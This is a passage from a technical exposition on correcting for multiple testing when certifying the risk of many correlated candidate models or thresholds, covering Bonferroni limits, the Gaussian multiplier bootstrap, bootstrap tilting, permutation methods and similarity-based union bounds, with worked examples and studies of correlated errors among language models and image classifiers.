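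Dey and Bhandari (2021), in *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal*, proved the much stronger result that, for any fixed ρ above zero, Bonferroni's error rate tends to 0 as m grows. In the shared-plus-individual model, Bonferroni's critical value and the largest individual part both grow like $\sqrt{2\log m}$, but the individual part is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so the gap between them widens. An error requires the shared part to close that gap, which becomes less and less likely because the shared part is a single normal variable that does not grow with m. Using Slepian's inequality, Dey and Bhandari extended the result to unequal correlations, provided they all stay above some fixed positive value.

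Datta and Dey cite a companion theorem that if no good candidate's margin exceeds some fixed number of standard errors, the chance that Bonferroni certifies any of them also tends to 0. This applies to a team with a fixed calibration set, since its margins cannot grow. With the corrected critical value, the chance stays above zero under further conditions on the number of good candidates.

These limits assume normal statistics with known variances, but error counts are only roughly normal. *Asymptotics in Multiple Hypotheses Testing under Dependence* (2024) covers non-normal distributions. Convergence is slow when the correlation is weak. At ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 tests, Das and Bhandari still found a rate of 0.044, so on most grids a small positive correlation makes Bonferroni only slightly conservative.

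Many grids consist of families, with several unrelated models and many settings of each. For this case, Datta and Dey split δ across the families by Šidák's formula and then apply the equal-correlation critical value inside each one. By Slepian's inequality, the method remains safe in the limit if candidates in different families are positively correlated. For ten unrelated families of 100 near-copies, with ρ = 0.9 inside each, the integral gives a critical value of about 3.26, which allows 156 errors and is equivalent to about 91 independent tests. That is far fewer than 1,000, but many more than the 11 for a single family of 1,000.

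### Thresholds on one score

Equal correlation poorly describes the most common grid, a series of thresholds on a single score. Neighbouring thresholds give nearly identical decisions, but the correlation between losses falls as the thresholds get further apart.

The correlation between the losses of two thresholds falls as the thresholds move apart. Suppose a system accepts a case when its score is above the threshold and rejects it otherwise. Two thresholds lead to different decisions only on examples whose scores lie between them, and exactly one of the two decisions is wrong on each of those. The disagreement rate is therefore the share of examples between the thresholds. Suppose every threshold in a range has a 10% error rate and 18% of all examples have scores in that range. If a thousand thresholds divide those examples evenly, the correlation is 0.999 between neighbours, 0.9 at 100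 places apart, 0.5 at 500 places, and about zero between the two ends.

The average correlation over all pairs of thresholds is about two-thirds. If a thousand candidates were equally correlated at that value, the effective number of tests would be about 91, but for the thresholds it is below 10. Equally correlated candidates each have some independent random variation in their error counts, so each new candidate adds to the effective number of tests. A threshold has almost no such variation, because its error count can differ from its neighbour's only through the few examples between them.

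For this reason a finer grid costs almost nothing. As the team divides the same range more and more finely, the chance that the largest of the normal statistics exceeds c rises towards a limit,

$$1 - \Phi(c)^2 + \varphi(c)\,[\,c\,\Phi(c) + \varphi(c)\,],$$

which equals 0.05 at c = 2.55. Whether there are a thousand thresholds or a million, a candidate that makes 165 errors can pass. Bonferroni's limit is 148 errors for a thousand and 129 for a million. In a real grid the error rate is not flat, and that helps further, because thresholds with risks well above α almost never pass by luck.

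When the correlation between distant candidates fades, Bonferroni's accuracy depends on how fast it fades. Datta and Dey (2026), in *Some Asymptotic Results on Multiple Testing under Weak Dependence*, prove that if the correlation between candidates k places apart shrinks faster than 1/log k and nearly all the hypotheses are true, the error rates of Šidák's correction and a slightly adjusted Bonferroni tend to exactly δ. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) identifies 1/log k as the critical rate. Proschan and Shaw (2011) had found a different form of this borderline in *Asymptotics of Bonferroni for dependent normal test statistics*. They showed that even when all correlations shrink to zero, Bonferroni's error rate can tend either to 0 or to about δ, depending on how fast they shrink.

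Whether these theorems apply depends on whether new candidates extend the grid or refine it. A genetic study that tests more of the genome adds variants far from the old ones, so the correlation between variants a given number of places apart stays the same. Adding thresholds within a fixed range raises the correlation at a given separation. Thresholds 100 places apart have a correlation of 0.9 on the grid of 1,000 and 0.99 on a grid of 10,000. Datta and Dey's condition also requires the largest correlation to stay bounded away from 1. Refining the grid violates this condition because the correlation between neighbouring thresholds approaches 1.

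### How correlated the errors of language models are

Grids often contain different models as well as different thresholds, and the correlation between different models' losses has to be measured. The most direct recent measurement is in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested nine language models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. Each judge labelled the same 1,000 items, and a label counted as an error if it differed from the majority label of 100 human annotators. The error rates were between 28% and 36%. The correlation between two judges' 0-1 errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across the 36 pairs. On two other datasets the averages were 0.35 and 0.33. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

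Kohli summarises this as about two effective votes, using Kish's formula $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ for k judges. That number describes how much averaging the judges reduces noise, which shared errors limit severely. The effective number of tests is a different quantity, because a multiplicity correction depends on how far the luckiest candidate's error count strays from its expected value. A correlation of 0.39 changes that much less. In the equal-correlation model, nine candidates with this correlation need about the same correction as seven independent ones. With a thousand such candidates, the limit would rise from 148 errors to about 151.

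Variants of one model are far more alike than separate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared answers to Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unknown quantity. Errors had a correlation of 0.59 between different models and typically about 0.9 between repeated answers from the same model. These are correlations between sizes of numerical errors, so they do not carry over exactly to 0-1 losses. But they fit what one would expect of a grid, where accounting for correlation should improve on Bonferroni a lot among settings of one model and only a little among separate models.

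Error correlations between models are higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had pairwise correlations from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation comes from the questions, because each model's error depends on the outcome, which is the same for all three.

Other studies measure how often two models give the same wrong answer, which is different from loss correlation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, against 33% for random choice, and 42% of the time on another, against 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% on a legal benchmark. These percentages don't measure how often both models are wrong together,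 and a 0-1 loss is the same whichever wrong option a model picks. Two models could err on unrelated sets of questions and still give the same wrong answer whenever both err.

Such counts are still useful for spotting near-copies under different names. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. If the trend has continued, Kohli's 0.39 may be too low for newer models, but a rise to 0.7 would move the limit for a thousand candidates from 151 errors to only 157.

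## Estimating the correction from the candidates' own losses

The critical value for a grid of candidates depends on how strongly their losses are correlated, which a team rarely knows in advance. But the team has scored every candidate on the same calibration examples, so it can see from the table of losses which candidates err together. The *Gaussian multiplier bootstrap* uses this table to estimate the critical value by simulation. It can remove most of the excess correction that Bonferroni applies to near-identical candidates, but its guarantee is only approximate.

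### The multiplier bootstrap

Let $L_{ij}$ be the loss of candidate j on example i, $\hat R_j$ the candidate's average loss over the n examples, and $s_j$ the standard deviation of its losses. The *max statistic* is the largest standardised estimation error over all candidates:

$$T = \max_{j}\; \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(R_j - \hat R_j)}{s_j}.$$

It is large when at least one candidate looks much better on the calibration set than it really is. Suppose the team knew the number c that T exceeds with probability δ. Then, with probability 1 − δ, every candidate's risk would be at or below its upper bound

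$$U_j = \hat R_j + c\,\frac{s_j}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and the team could safely certify every candidate with $U_j \le \alpha$. Nobody can compute T, because the true risks are unknown. The bootstrap generates random numbers with approximately the same distribution.

1. Arrange the losses in a table with n rows, one per example, and m columns, one per candidate.
2. In each column, subtract the mean $\hat R_j$ and divide by $s_j$. Call the results $z_{ij}$.
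3. Draw one random weight $e_i$ per example from the standard normal distribution, and use that weight for every candidate.
4. For each candidate, compute $W_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i e_i z_{ij}$, and record the largest of the m values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 10,000, and take the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded maxima as c. For δ = 0.05, this is the 9,500th smallest.
6. Certify each candidate whose upper bound $U_j$ is at most α.

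Sharing the weights in step 3 carries the correlation over. Once the table is fixed, the weights are the only random part, so each $W_j$ is exactly normal with mean zero and variance one. The weights of different examples are independent, so only products from the same example contribute to the covariance of two candidates:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_j, W_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{ij}\,z_{ik}.$$

The correlation between two candidates' simulated errors is the correlation between their losses in the calibration set. If two candidates err on the same examples, a large weight on one of those examples moves both simulated errors together. If the team drew a separate weight for each candidate on each example, the simulated errors would be independent, and a grid of a thousand candidates would get Šidák's critical value of 3.88 however similar the candidates were.

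Apart from simulation noise, the simulated c never exceeds Bonferroni's normal critical value, because the union bound also applies to the $W_j$. More repetitions reduce the noise. At δ = 0.05, the tail probability beyond the estimated quantile has a standard error of about 0.007 with 1,000 repetitions and about 0.002 with 10,000.

The team never has to build the m-by-m correlation matrix, because each repetition only multiplies the table by a list of weights. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) uses this property to rank language models on separate tasks, where the many estimated gaps between models are strongly dependent. Its simulated bands sort models into those certified to be in the top K, those certified to be outside it, and those left unresolved.

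Drawing one weight per example is valid only if the examples are independent. If the calibration set has fifty alarms from one patient, the team should draw one weight per patient and compute the standard deviations from patient totals.

### Three candidates by hand

Suppose we test three candidates, A, B and C, on ten examples. A and B are both wrong on examples 1 and 2, and C is wrong on examples 1 and 3. Each candidate has an observed risk of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so in the standardised table a mistake becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and a correct answer becomes −0.5. The last column gives one draw of the weights.

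| Example | A | B | C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.9 |
| 4 to 10 (each) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 in total |

For A, the weighted sum is 2 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × (−0.9) − 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.80, and dividing by √10 gives 1.20. B has the same column, so it also gets 1.20. For C, the sum is 2.2 − 0.3 − 1.8 − 0.05 = 0.05, which gives 0.02. The team records the largest value, 1.20.

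In a second draw, the first three weights are −0.5, 0.4 and 1.6, and the other seven add up to −1.2. A and B get −0.13 and C gets 0.82, so the team records 0.82.

B never changes the maximum, because it always has the same value as A. C sometimes does, but less often than an unrelated candidate would, because it shares A's mistake on example 1, and their losses have a correlation of 0.375. Over many draws, the 95% quantile of the maximum settles at about 1.93, compared with 1.645 for a single candidate, 2.12 for three independent candidates, and 2.13 for Bonferroni. The bootstrap accounts for the duplicate even though no one has to identify it beforehand.

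Ten examples are far too few for a useful certificate, since A's upper bound is 0.2 + 1.93 × 0.126, or about 0.44. The arithmetic is the same for a table of 2,000 examples by 1,000 candidates. If the candidates have a loss correlation of 0.9, the simulation should give a critical value near 2.60 instead of Bonferroni's 3.89.

### How good the approximation is

The main theoretical result, proved by Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012) in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums*, is that the method's error rate approaches δ as n grows, even if the candidates greatly outnumber the examples.

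The first step compares the largest of m averages with the largest of m normal variables that have the same covariances. The difference between the two distributions shrinks as a power of n. The second step replaces the unknown true covariances with the estimates in the table. The resulting error depends on the largest discrepancy between the estimated and true covariances over all pairs of candidates. A thousand candidates have about half a million pairs, but for losses between 0 and 1 the largest discrepancy grows only with the square root of log m.

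Both steps need a guarantee that a small mistake in the critical value changes the error rate only slightly. *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap*, a review by Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2022), cites such a guarantee, Nazarov's inequality. Under this inequality, the largest of m normal variables with variance one falls in a given interval of width w with probability at most $w(\sqrt{2\log m} + 2)$. For a thousand candidates this is 5.7w, which is loose for nearly identical candidates. With a loss correlation of 0.9, lowering the critical value by 0.06 raises the family-wise error rate by less than 0.01, while the inequality's bound on the increase is 0.34.

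The theorem places no limit on the correlations, so it covers grids whose candidates are nearly or even exactly identical. Older approximations for the maximum of many statistics require weak dependence, but losses across a grid of thresholds are strongly dependent. The theorem does require every candidate's loss variance to stay above a fixed positive number, and Chernozhukov and colleagues note that this condition cannot be dropped in general.

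The theorem is about large n and gives no usable error bound for a particular calibration set. For bounded losses, the 2012 result requires $(\log m)^7/n$ to be small, but it is about 375 in the running example. The review gives a better rate, with an error bound of an unspecified constant times $(\log^5(mn)/n)^{1/4}$, but this quantity is still about 4.2 in the example. A bound above 1 is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Evidence that the method works with a few hundred or a few thousand examples therefore has to come from simulations.

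Other forms of the bootstrap behave the same way in large samples. In the ordinary bootstrap, the team draws n examples from the calibration set with replacement and recomputes every candidate's average loss on the new sample. Each draw again takes a whole row of the table, which preserves the correlations between candidates.

### When errors are rare

The condition on the variances often fails in practice, because the candidates a team most wants to certify make few errors. Suppose a candidate makes no errors on 200 examples. Its column is all zeros, so its standard deviation is zero and its upper bound is 0 + c × 0 = 0 whatever the critical value. The exact 95% binomial upper bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/200}$, or about 1.5%. If the risk limit is 1%, a candidate whose risk is exactly 1% makes no errors on 200 examples about 13% of the time, and passes whenever it does. Even with a single candidate,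 the chance of a false certificate is therefore well above the 5% the team allowed.

One error makes the normal bound positive but still much too low. With one error in 200, the normal bound for a single candidate is 1.32%, while the exact bound is 2.35%. A candidate that is lucky on the calibration set has a low average loss and a low estimated standard deviation, both of which lower the bound. Searching a grid for the candidate with the fewest errors makes such cases more likely.

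The effect is smaller when there are many errors, but it remains. In the running example, a bound that uses the candidate's own standard deviation and Bonferroni's critical value of 3.89 certifies candidates with up to 153 errors, while the exact binomial test allows 149. A candidate whose true error rate is at the limit makes 153 or fewer errors with probability about 0.00017, over three times the intended 0.00005. At the lower critical value of 2.60, the bound allows 167 errors, and the exact test at the corresponding level allows 165.

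A simple fix for the 0-1 loss is to use the simulation only for the correction and keep the exact p-values. A critical value of 2.60 corresponds to a level of 0.0047 per candidate, so the team certifies every candidate whose exact binomial p-value is at most 0.0047. A candidate with no errors in 200 then gets a bound of about 2.6% instead of 0. The guarantee is still approximate because the level comes from a normal approximation, but a column of zeros is no longer enough for a certificate.

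### Reweighting the examples instead

*Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2023) uses a different bootstrap, called *bootstrap tilting*, that handles skewed error counts better. Its single-candidate version goes back to Bradley Efron. The idea is to give the examples that the candidate got wrong more weight than the others and then draw new samples from the weighted set. As the weight on the mistakes rises, so does the candidate's risk in the weighted set, and it becomes rarer for a sample to contain as few errors as the team observed. The method raises the weight until such a sample has probability δ, and takes the risk in the weighted set as the upper bound. One set of ordinary resamples is enough, because the method can calculate how much more or less likely each of them would be under the new weights.

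For the 0-1 loss, the number of errors in a weighted sample is binomial, so the bound should be close to the exact one.

To handle several models, Rink and Brannath add a correction based on the max statistic. They score every model on the same resamples and replace each score by its rank, scaled to between 0 and 1, among that model's own resampled scores. This makes models with different spreads comparable. In each resample they record the highest rank over all models. If the 95% quantile of these maxima is 0.99, for example, the method tilts the selected model's examples until a result as good as the observed one has probability 0.01 instead of 0.05. Models that are near-copies of each other have similar ranks in each resample, which keeps the quantile close to 0.95.

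Rink and Brannath tested the method in simulations of binary classification. They generated 200 or 400 observations for experiments on accuracy, and 400 or 600 for those on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. A quarter of the observations served as the evaluation set, so the bounds were computed from only 50 to 150 examples. One kind of data had 1,000 independent features, of which 10 mattered, and the other had correlated features, non-linear effects and 1% of labels wrong. On each dataset they trained 100 versions of a lasso model, a regression that drops weak features, with different penalty strengths. They then evaluated either the best version, the top 10%, or all versions within one standard error of the best on the evaluation set, and measured the final model's true performance on 20,000 further observations.

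Each configuration was run 5,000 times to measure coverage, the share of runs in which the lower bound on performance was correct. The target was 95%, and a method was classed as too lenient if its coverage fell below 94.69%, one standard error under the target. The corrected tilting bounds had coverage above 95% in most configurations, and their coverage varied least among the seven methods. They were slightly conservative on the simpler data. DeLong's interval, a standard interval for the AUC, was clearly too lenient. These results support the method for small evaluation sets and roughly a dozen similar models. They are weaker evidence for a grid of a thousand candidates, where the correction depends on much more extreme quantiles.

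Rink and Brannath also applied the method to a breast-cancer dataset, using 175 cases for evaluation. Six of the 100 lasso models were within one standard error of the best, and all six had an accuracy of 96.0%. The table gives upper bounds on the error rate, which are 100% minus the paper's lower bounds on accuracy.

| Method | One model, chosen beforehand | Best of 6 | Best of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
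| Exact binomial, Šidák's correction | 7.4% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Tilting, Šidák's correction | 7.1% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Tilting, max-type correction | n/a | 7.2% | 8.0% |

Choosing among six models raises the tilting bound by 1.6 percentage points with Šidák's correction but by only 0.1 with the max-type correction, presumably because neighbouring penalties produce nearly the same model. However, the resulting bound of 7.2% is below the exact bound of 7.4% for a single model, so a small part of the apparent gain comes from tilting being more lenient than the exact method.

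Tilting also fails if a model makes no errors, because every example then has the same loss and no reweighting can change the risk. Rink and Brannath recommend switching to the exact binomial bound in that case, which never arose in their simulations.

### Selecting low-risk cancer patients

Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, show how to build a simulated band when some thresholds select very few patients. They wanted to select lung-cancer patients who were unlikely to die or suffer another specified event within a few months, for example to enrol them in a trial of less intensive treatment. A survival model predicts each patient's probability of staying event-free, and the rule selects everyone whose probability is above a threshold. The candidates are 200 thresholds, the risk limit is an event rate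 of 10% among the selected patients, and δ is 0.10.

This risk is the number of events among selected patients divided by the number selected, and both numbers vary from sample to sample. Sesia and Svetnik therefore replace the standardised loss with each patient's approximate influence on the ratio. A selected patient's influence is their outcome minus the estimated event rate, divided by the share of patients selected. Every other patient's influence is zero. Follow-up ended early for some patients, so Sesia and Svetnik adjust the outcomes for the missing information.

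The remaining steps are the multiplier bootstrap, with one random weight per patient and 1,000 repetitions. Sesia and Svetnik add two safeguards against noisy thresholds. They use a 95% upper confidence bound for each standard deviation, so that an estimate that is too small by chance doesn't make the bound too tight. They also exclude from the simulation any threshold that selects fewer than 15 calibration patients and set its upper bound to 1, so it can never be certified. When they evaluate a single threshold that selects so few patients, they use a finite-sample bound instead. Across a whole grid, that bound would need its own correction for multiplicity, which would make it useless.

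Leaving out small selections does not harm validity because the decision depends only on how many patients a threshold selects, not on their outcomes. But 15 patients is a low minimum. With a true event rate of 10%, a group of 15 has no events about 21% of the time, and the exact 95% upper bound for a group of 15 with no events is 18%. The inflated standard deviation helps, but some risk of a false certificate remains at the strictest thresholds.

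To check the guarantee, Sesia and Svetnik simulated event times from models they had fitted to records of 7,000 patients. In each of 100 repetitions, they used 5,000 patients for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for screening. The table shows the average number of patients selected out of 1,000 and, in brackets, the estimated probability that the true event rate exceeded 10%.

| Method | 2-month horizon | 3-month horizon |
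|---|---|---|
| No correction for choosing the threshold | 704 (0.14) | 303 (0.19) |
| Simulated band | 548 (0.04) | 72 (0.00) |
| Thresholds tested in a fixed order | 601 (0.05) | 126 (0.06) |
| Best rule, if the true risks were known | 840 (0.00) | 538 (0.35) |

The last row keeps the average event rate at 10%, so its bracketed figures reflect chance variation around the limit. Without any correction, the failure probability was at most about twice the 10% target. The union bound for 200 thresholds would allow it to reach 1, so neighbouring thresholds clearly fail together. The simulated band kept the failure probability well below the target, but it selected fewer patients than testing thresholds in a fixed order. When calibration data were scarce, the band selected more. On the patients' real outcomes with a three-month horizon, the band selected 195 patients on average and the fixed-order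 method selected 346.

The band is conservative partly because it has to hold at every threshold it covers, including those whose event rates are far from 10% and which are very unlikely to be falsely certified. The inflated standard deviations make it more conservative still. The experiments didn't include a Bonferroni band, so they don't show how much the simulation improved on Bonferroni.

### Certifying more candidates in steps

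The bootstrap has a step-down version, just as Holm's method is the step-down version of Bonferroni. The statisticians Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf developed the general approach, and Chernozhukov and colleagues apply their own theory to it. The team computes the critical value over the whole grid and certifies the candidates that pass. It then recomputes the critical value from the remaining candidates' columns, certifies any that now pass, and repeats this until no more do. It can reuse the same random weights throughout.

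The procedure is safe because adding candidates can't lower the maximum. When the first round that certifies a bad candidate begins, all the bad candidates are still in the grid, so the critical value is at least as high as one computed from the bad candidates alone. A false certificate therefore requires the max statistic of the bad candidates to exceed the critical value computed from them alone, which happens with probability about δ.

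As with Holm's method, any gain comes only after the first round, and it is small when the candidates are nearly identical. With a thousand candidates and a loss correlation of 0.9, certifying half of them lowers the critical value from about 2.60 to 2.53, which allows each remaining candidate about one more error.

### Permutation, and why it answers a different question

In genetics, the usual way to account for dependence is Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's permutation method. Suppose a laboratory has measured thousands of genes in two groups of people and tests each gene for a difference between the groups. If no gene differs, the group labels are arbitrary, and shuffling them gives an equally likely dataset. The method shuffles the labels many times, recomputes all the p-values after each shuffle and records the smallest. The δ quantile of these minima is the cut-off for the real p-values.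 Each person's measurements stay together during the shuffle, and this preserves the correlations between genes.

This argument directly covers only the case where no gene differs. When some genes do differ, the standard proof that the procedure controls the family-wise error rate assumes *subset pivotality*, which means that the p-values of the true null hypotheses have the same joint distribution whether or not the other null hypotheses are true.

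Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic Optimality of the Westfall-Young Permutation Procedure for Multiple Testing Under Dependence*, proved that the permutation method is close to the best possible in some settings. They compared its cut-off with an oracle cut-off, the largest single cut-off that controls the error rate, which can be found only by knowing which hypotheses are true and how the p-values depend on one another. As the number of tests grows, the permutation cut-off at level δ is at least as large as the oracle cut-off at any level below δ, with probability tending to one. The theorem requires the tests to fall into independent blocks, each much smaller than the square root of the number of blocks, with far fewer real effects than blocks. Dependence within a block can take any form, and the sample size can stay fixed if the p-values are fine-grained enough.

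Meinshausen and colleagues also simulated two groups of 50 with between 100 and 10,000 hypotheses, ten of them false. The permutation method found between 20% and 250% more of the real effects than Holm's method, and the gains were largest when there were many strongly correlated tests. When correlation decreased with distance, the permutation method's family-wise error rate was between 0.03 and 0.04, against a target of 0.05, while Bonferroni's was below 0.02. With correlated blocks, the permutation method's rate ranged from 0.04 to 0.07, which Meinshausen and colleagues attribute to the finite number of simulations and permutations.

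This optimality result doesn't carry over to certification. A grid of thresholds on one score is a single block, not many independent ones. More importantly, permutation needs a null hypothesis under which some rearrangement of the data leaves its distribution unchanged. The hypothesis that two models are equally good can supply one if their losses are interchangeable, because the team can then swap them on any example. The hypothesis that a candidate's risk exceeds 0.10 offers no such rearrangement. Shuffling the candidate's losses among the examples doesn't change its error count. Flipping the sign of each loss minus 0.10 would require the differences to be symmetric around zero, but for the 0-1 loss they are either 0.9 or −0.1. Certification therefore relies on a bootstrap, which approximates the sampling noise and doesn't need a symmetry.

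### Counting tests from eigenvalues

A quicker method, also common in genetics, estimates the effective number of tests from the correlation matrix and divides δ by that number. The estimate usually starts from the matrix's eigenvalues, which add up to m and measure how much of the total variation lies along each independent direction. Every eigenvalue is 1 if the candidates are uncorrelated, while identical candidates give one eigenvalue of m and the rest 0.

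One widely used formula is

$$m_{\mathrm{eff}} = 1 + (m-1)\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)}{m}\right),$$

where Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues. It gives m for uncorrelated candidates and 1 for identical ones, but between these extremes it can be far off. If every pair has correlation ρ, the formula reduces to $1 + (m-1)(1-\rho^2)$. For a thousand candidates with ρ = 0.9, that is about 191, while the correct number at δ = 0.05 is about 11. For the thousand thresholds on one score, whose correlation falls steadily with distance, it gives about 500 instead of fewer than 10. Doubling the number of thresholds in the same range would double the estimate, although the correction that the grid really needs would hardly change.

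Another rule counts how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to account for 99.5% of the total. It gives about 40 for the thresholds, which is better but still too cautious. On other grids it is too lenient. If a thousand candidates all have pairwise correlation 0.996, the first eigenvalue accounts for 99.6% of the total, so the rule counts a single test and applies no correction. The true family-wise error rate would then be about 7.5% instead of 5%.

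These shortcuts have no guarantee because the eigenvalues don't determine how often the largest estimation error exceeds a high limit. The shortcuts also give the same effective number of tests for every δ, although the true number rises as δ falls. Meinshausen and colleagues argue that, where their theorem applies, ad hoc proposals are unnecessary because the permutation method already comes close to the best single cut-off. For certification, the team can simulate the max statistic directly at its chosen δ, using the same table of losses that supplies the correlation matrix.

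## Finite-sample bounds for similar or nested candidates

The bootstrap reaches its stated error rate only as the calibration set grows. Some other corrections also use the dependence between candidates but hold for any number of examples. They require that the candidates either fall into groups whose members make nearly the same mistakes, or are thresholds with nested errors, where a lenient threshold makes every error that a stricter one makes.

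### One representative for each group

Write $D_j = R_j - \hat R_j$ for the amount by which candidate j's risk exceeds its observed error rate. A false certificate requires a large $D_j$, so the team wants a margin t that every $D_j$ stays below with probability 1 − δ. The plain union bound adds up the m probabilities of reaching t. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, hold one representative, candidate 1, to a slightly smaller margin t − s. For any s between 0 and t,

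$$\Pr\Big(\max_j D_j \ge t\Big) \le \Pr(D_1 \ge t-s) + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \Pr(D_j \ge t \text{ and } D_1 < t-s).$$

This is still a union bound, so it holds however the candidates depend on one another. The representative's term is slightly larger than before, because its gap reaches t − s more often than t. The other candidates' terms are much smaller if those candidates resemble the representative. For candidate j's gap to reach t while candidate 1's stays below t − s, the two gaps must differ by more than s. Examples on which both candidates have the same loss add nothing to the observed difference, so at a disagreement rate of 1.8%, only about 36 of the 2,000 calibration examples can contribute to it.

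A large grid may need several representatives. Mania and colleagues define a *similarity cover* as a set of predictors such that every candidate has one with a risk at least as high as its own and one with a risk no higher, both with the same 0-1 loss as the candidate on at least a given share of new examples. The predictors in the cover need not be on the grid. If that share is 1 − d and the smallest cover has N members, their theorem gives

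$$\Pr\Big(\max_j |D_j| \ge t\Big) \le 2N e^{-nt^2/2} + 2m\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nt}{4}\log\Big(1+\frac{t}{4d}\Big)\Big).$$

The proof assigns each candidate to a representative and sets s = t/2. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a representative's gap reaches t/2, which gives the first term. The second term comes from the difference between a candidate's loss and its representative's, which is −1, 0 or 1 and is non-zero with probability at most d. When d is small, a sum of these differences is usually close to its expected value. The logarithm of the full grid size therefore matters less as the candidates become more similar.

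However, halving the margin makes the bound much looser. Certification needs only a one-sided bound, so the factors of 2 disappear. Even so, for a thousand identical candidates (N = 1 and d = 0) in the running example, the formula gives a margin of 0.055, while Bonferroni with Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.050. At δ = 0.05, the theorem beats Bonferroni for identical candidates only when the grid has more than 8,000 of them.

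For their numerical results, Mania and colleagues therefore choose the best s by computer and replace the inequalities with exact probabilities. Two models' error rates and agreement determine the joint distribution of their 0-1 losses, so the computer can evaluate every term in the refined union bound.

Under the normal approximation, this version does well on near-copies. If every candidate in the running example has a loss correlation of 0.9 with the representative, the critical value falls from Bonferroni's 3.89 to about 2.96, which allows 160 errors instead of 148. If all pairs have that correlation, the exact answer is 165. The refined bound comes close to this using only each candidate's correlation with the representative.

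### What the gain was for image classifiers

Mania and colleagues wanted to explain why researchers could reuse public test sets for years with little visible overfitting. For 66 image classifiers built for ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 validation images, they measured how often each pair of models was either both right or both wrong. The average was 0.85, compared with 0.62 if the models had erred independently. They then calculated how many models a team could test while keeping every observed accuracy within one percentage point of the truth with probability 95%. If each model has the average accuracy of 75.6%, the plain union bound allows 257,397 models, and the refined bound allows about four times as many.

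They also ran an automatic search over network designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, and compared the 20 designs it ranked highest with 20 drawn at random. The loss correlations in the table come from applying the earlier formula for ρ to the agreement values. The last two columns give the ratio of the number of testable models to the number under the plain union bound.

| Models | Error rate | Agreement of losses | Loss correlation | Gain, refined bound | Gain, "naive Bayes" |
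|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 ImageNet classifiers | 24.4% | 85% | 0.59 | about 4 | about 400 |
| 20 random designs, CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 97.5% | 0.60 | 9.9 | 16,000 |
| 20 top-ranked designs, CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 97.6% | 0.60 | 12.0 | 34,000 |

The loss correlation is almost the same in all three rows, although the CIFAR-10 designs agree far more often.

Even a large change in the number of models changes the margin only slightly. On ImageNet, the plain union bound would also allow four times as many models if the margin were 1.05 percentage points instead of 1. In the running example, counting 250 candidates instead of 1,000 would cut the Hoeffding margin from 0.050 to 0.046, or about 7%. The real gain would be smaller because Mania and colleagues found that the factor grows quickly with the margin, and the running example's Bonferroni margin is 3.9 standard errors, compared with about 5.2 for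 one percentage point on ImageNet. At a correlation of 0.6, the refined bound has the same effect in the running example as counting about 560 candidates, and it allows 150 errors instead of 148.

The last column of the table uses a stronger assumption, which Mania and colleagues call naive Bayes. It divides examples into easy ones, which every model gets right, and hard ones, on which the models make mistakes independently of one another. The team can then compute the chance of a large gap for all the models at once. On ImageNet, this allows about 100 million models.

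Real classifiers do not fit this description well. With an error rate of 24.4% and an agreement of 85%, the assumption implies that all 66 models would be right on about 65% of images and all 66 wrong on practically none. In fact, all 66 were right on 27.8% of images and all wrong on 4.7%. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that the models do not err independently on hard images, and argue that the true number of testable models is probably even higher.

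The misfit may matter less than it seems, because error counts over 50,000 images are close to jointly normal, and the joint distribution of normal variables depends only on their pairwise correlations. The equal-correlation formula from earlier gives a number of the same order, 100 million or somewhat more, without dividing images into easy and hard. Its assumption that every pair of models is equally similar is questionable. The 66 models range from the early AlexNet to much more accurate networks, and if a few are less similar to the rest, the largest error among the 66 can be larger than the formula predicts.

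### Similarity has to be known, too

The refined bound is exact only if the team knows how often each candidate and its representative would agree on new examples. Mania and colleagues used the average agreement they had measured, 0.85, and required every pair to reach it. Their calculation also treats the true error rates as known. They leave for future work a statistical procedure that uses similarity to give reliable bounds.

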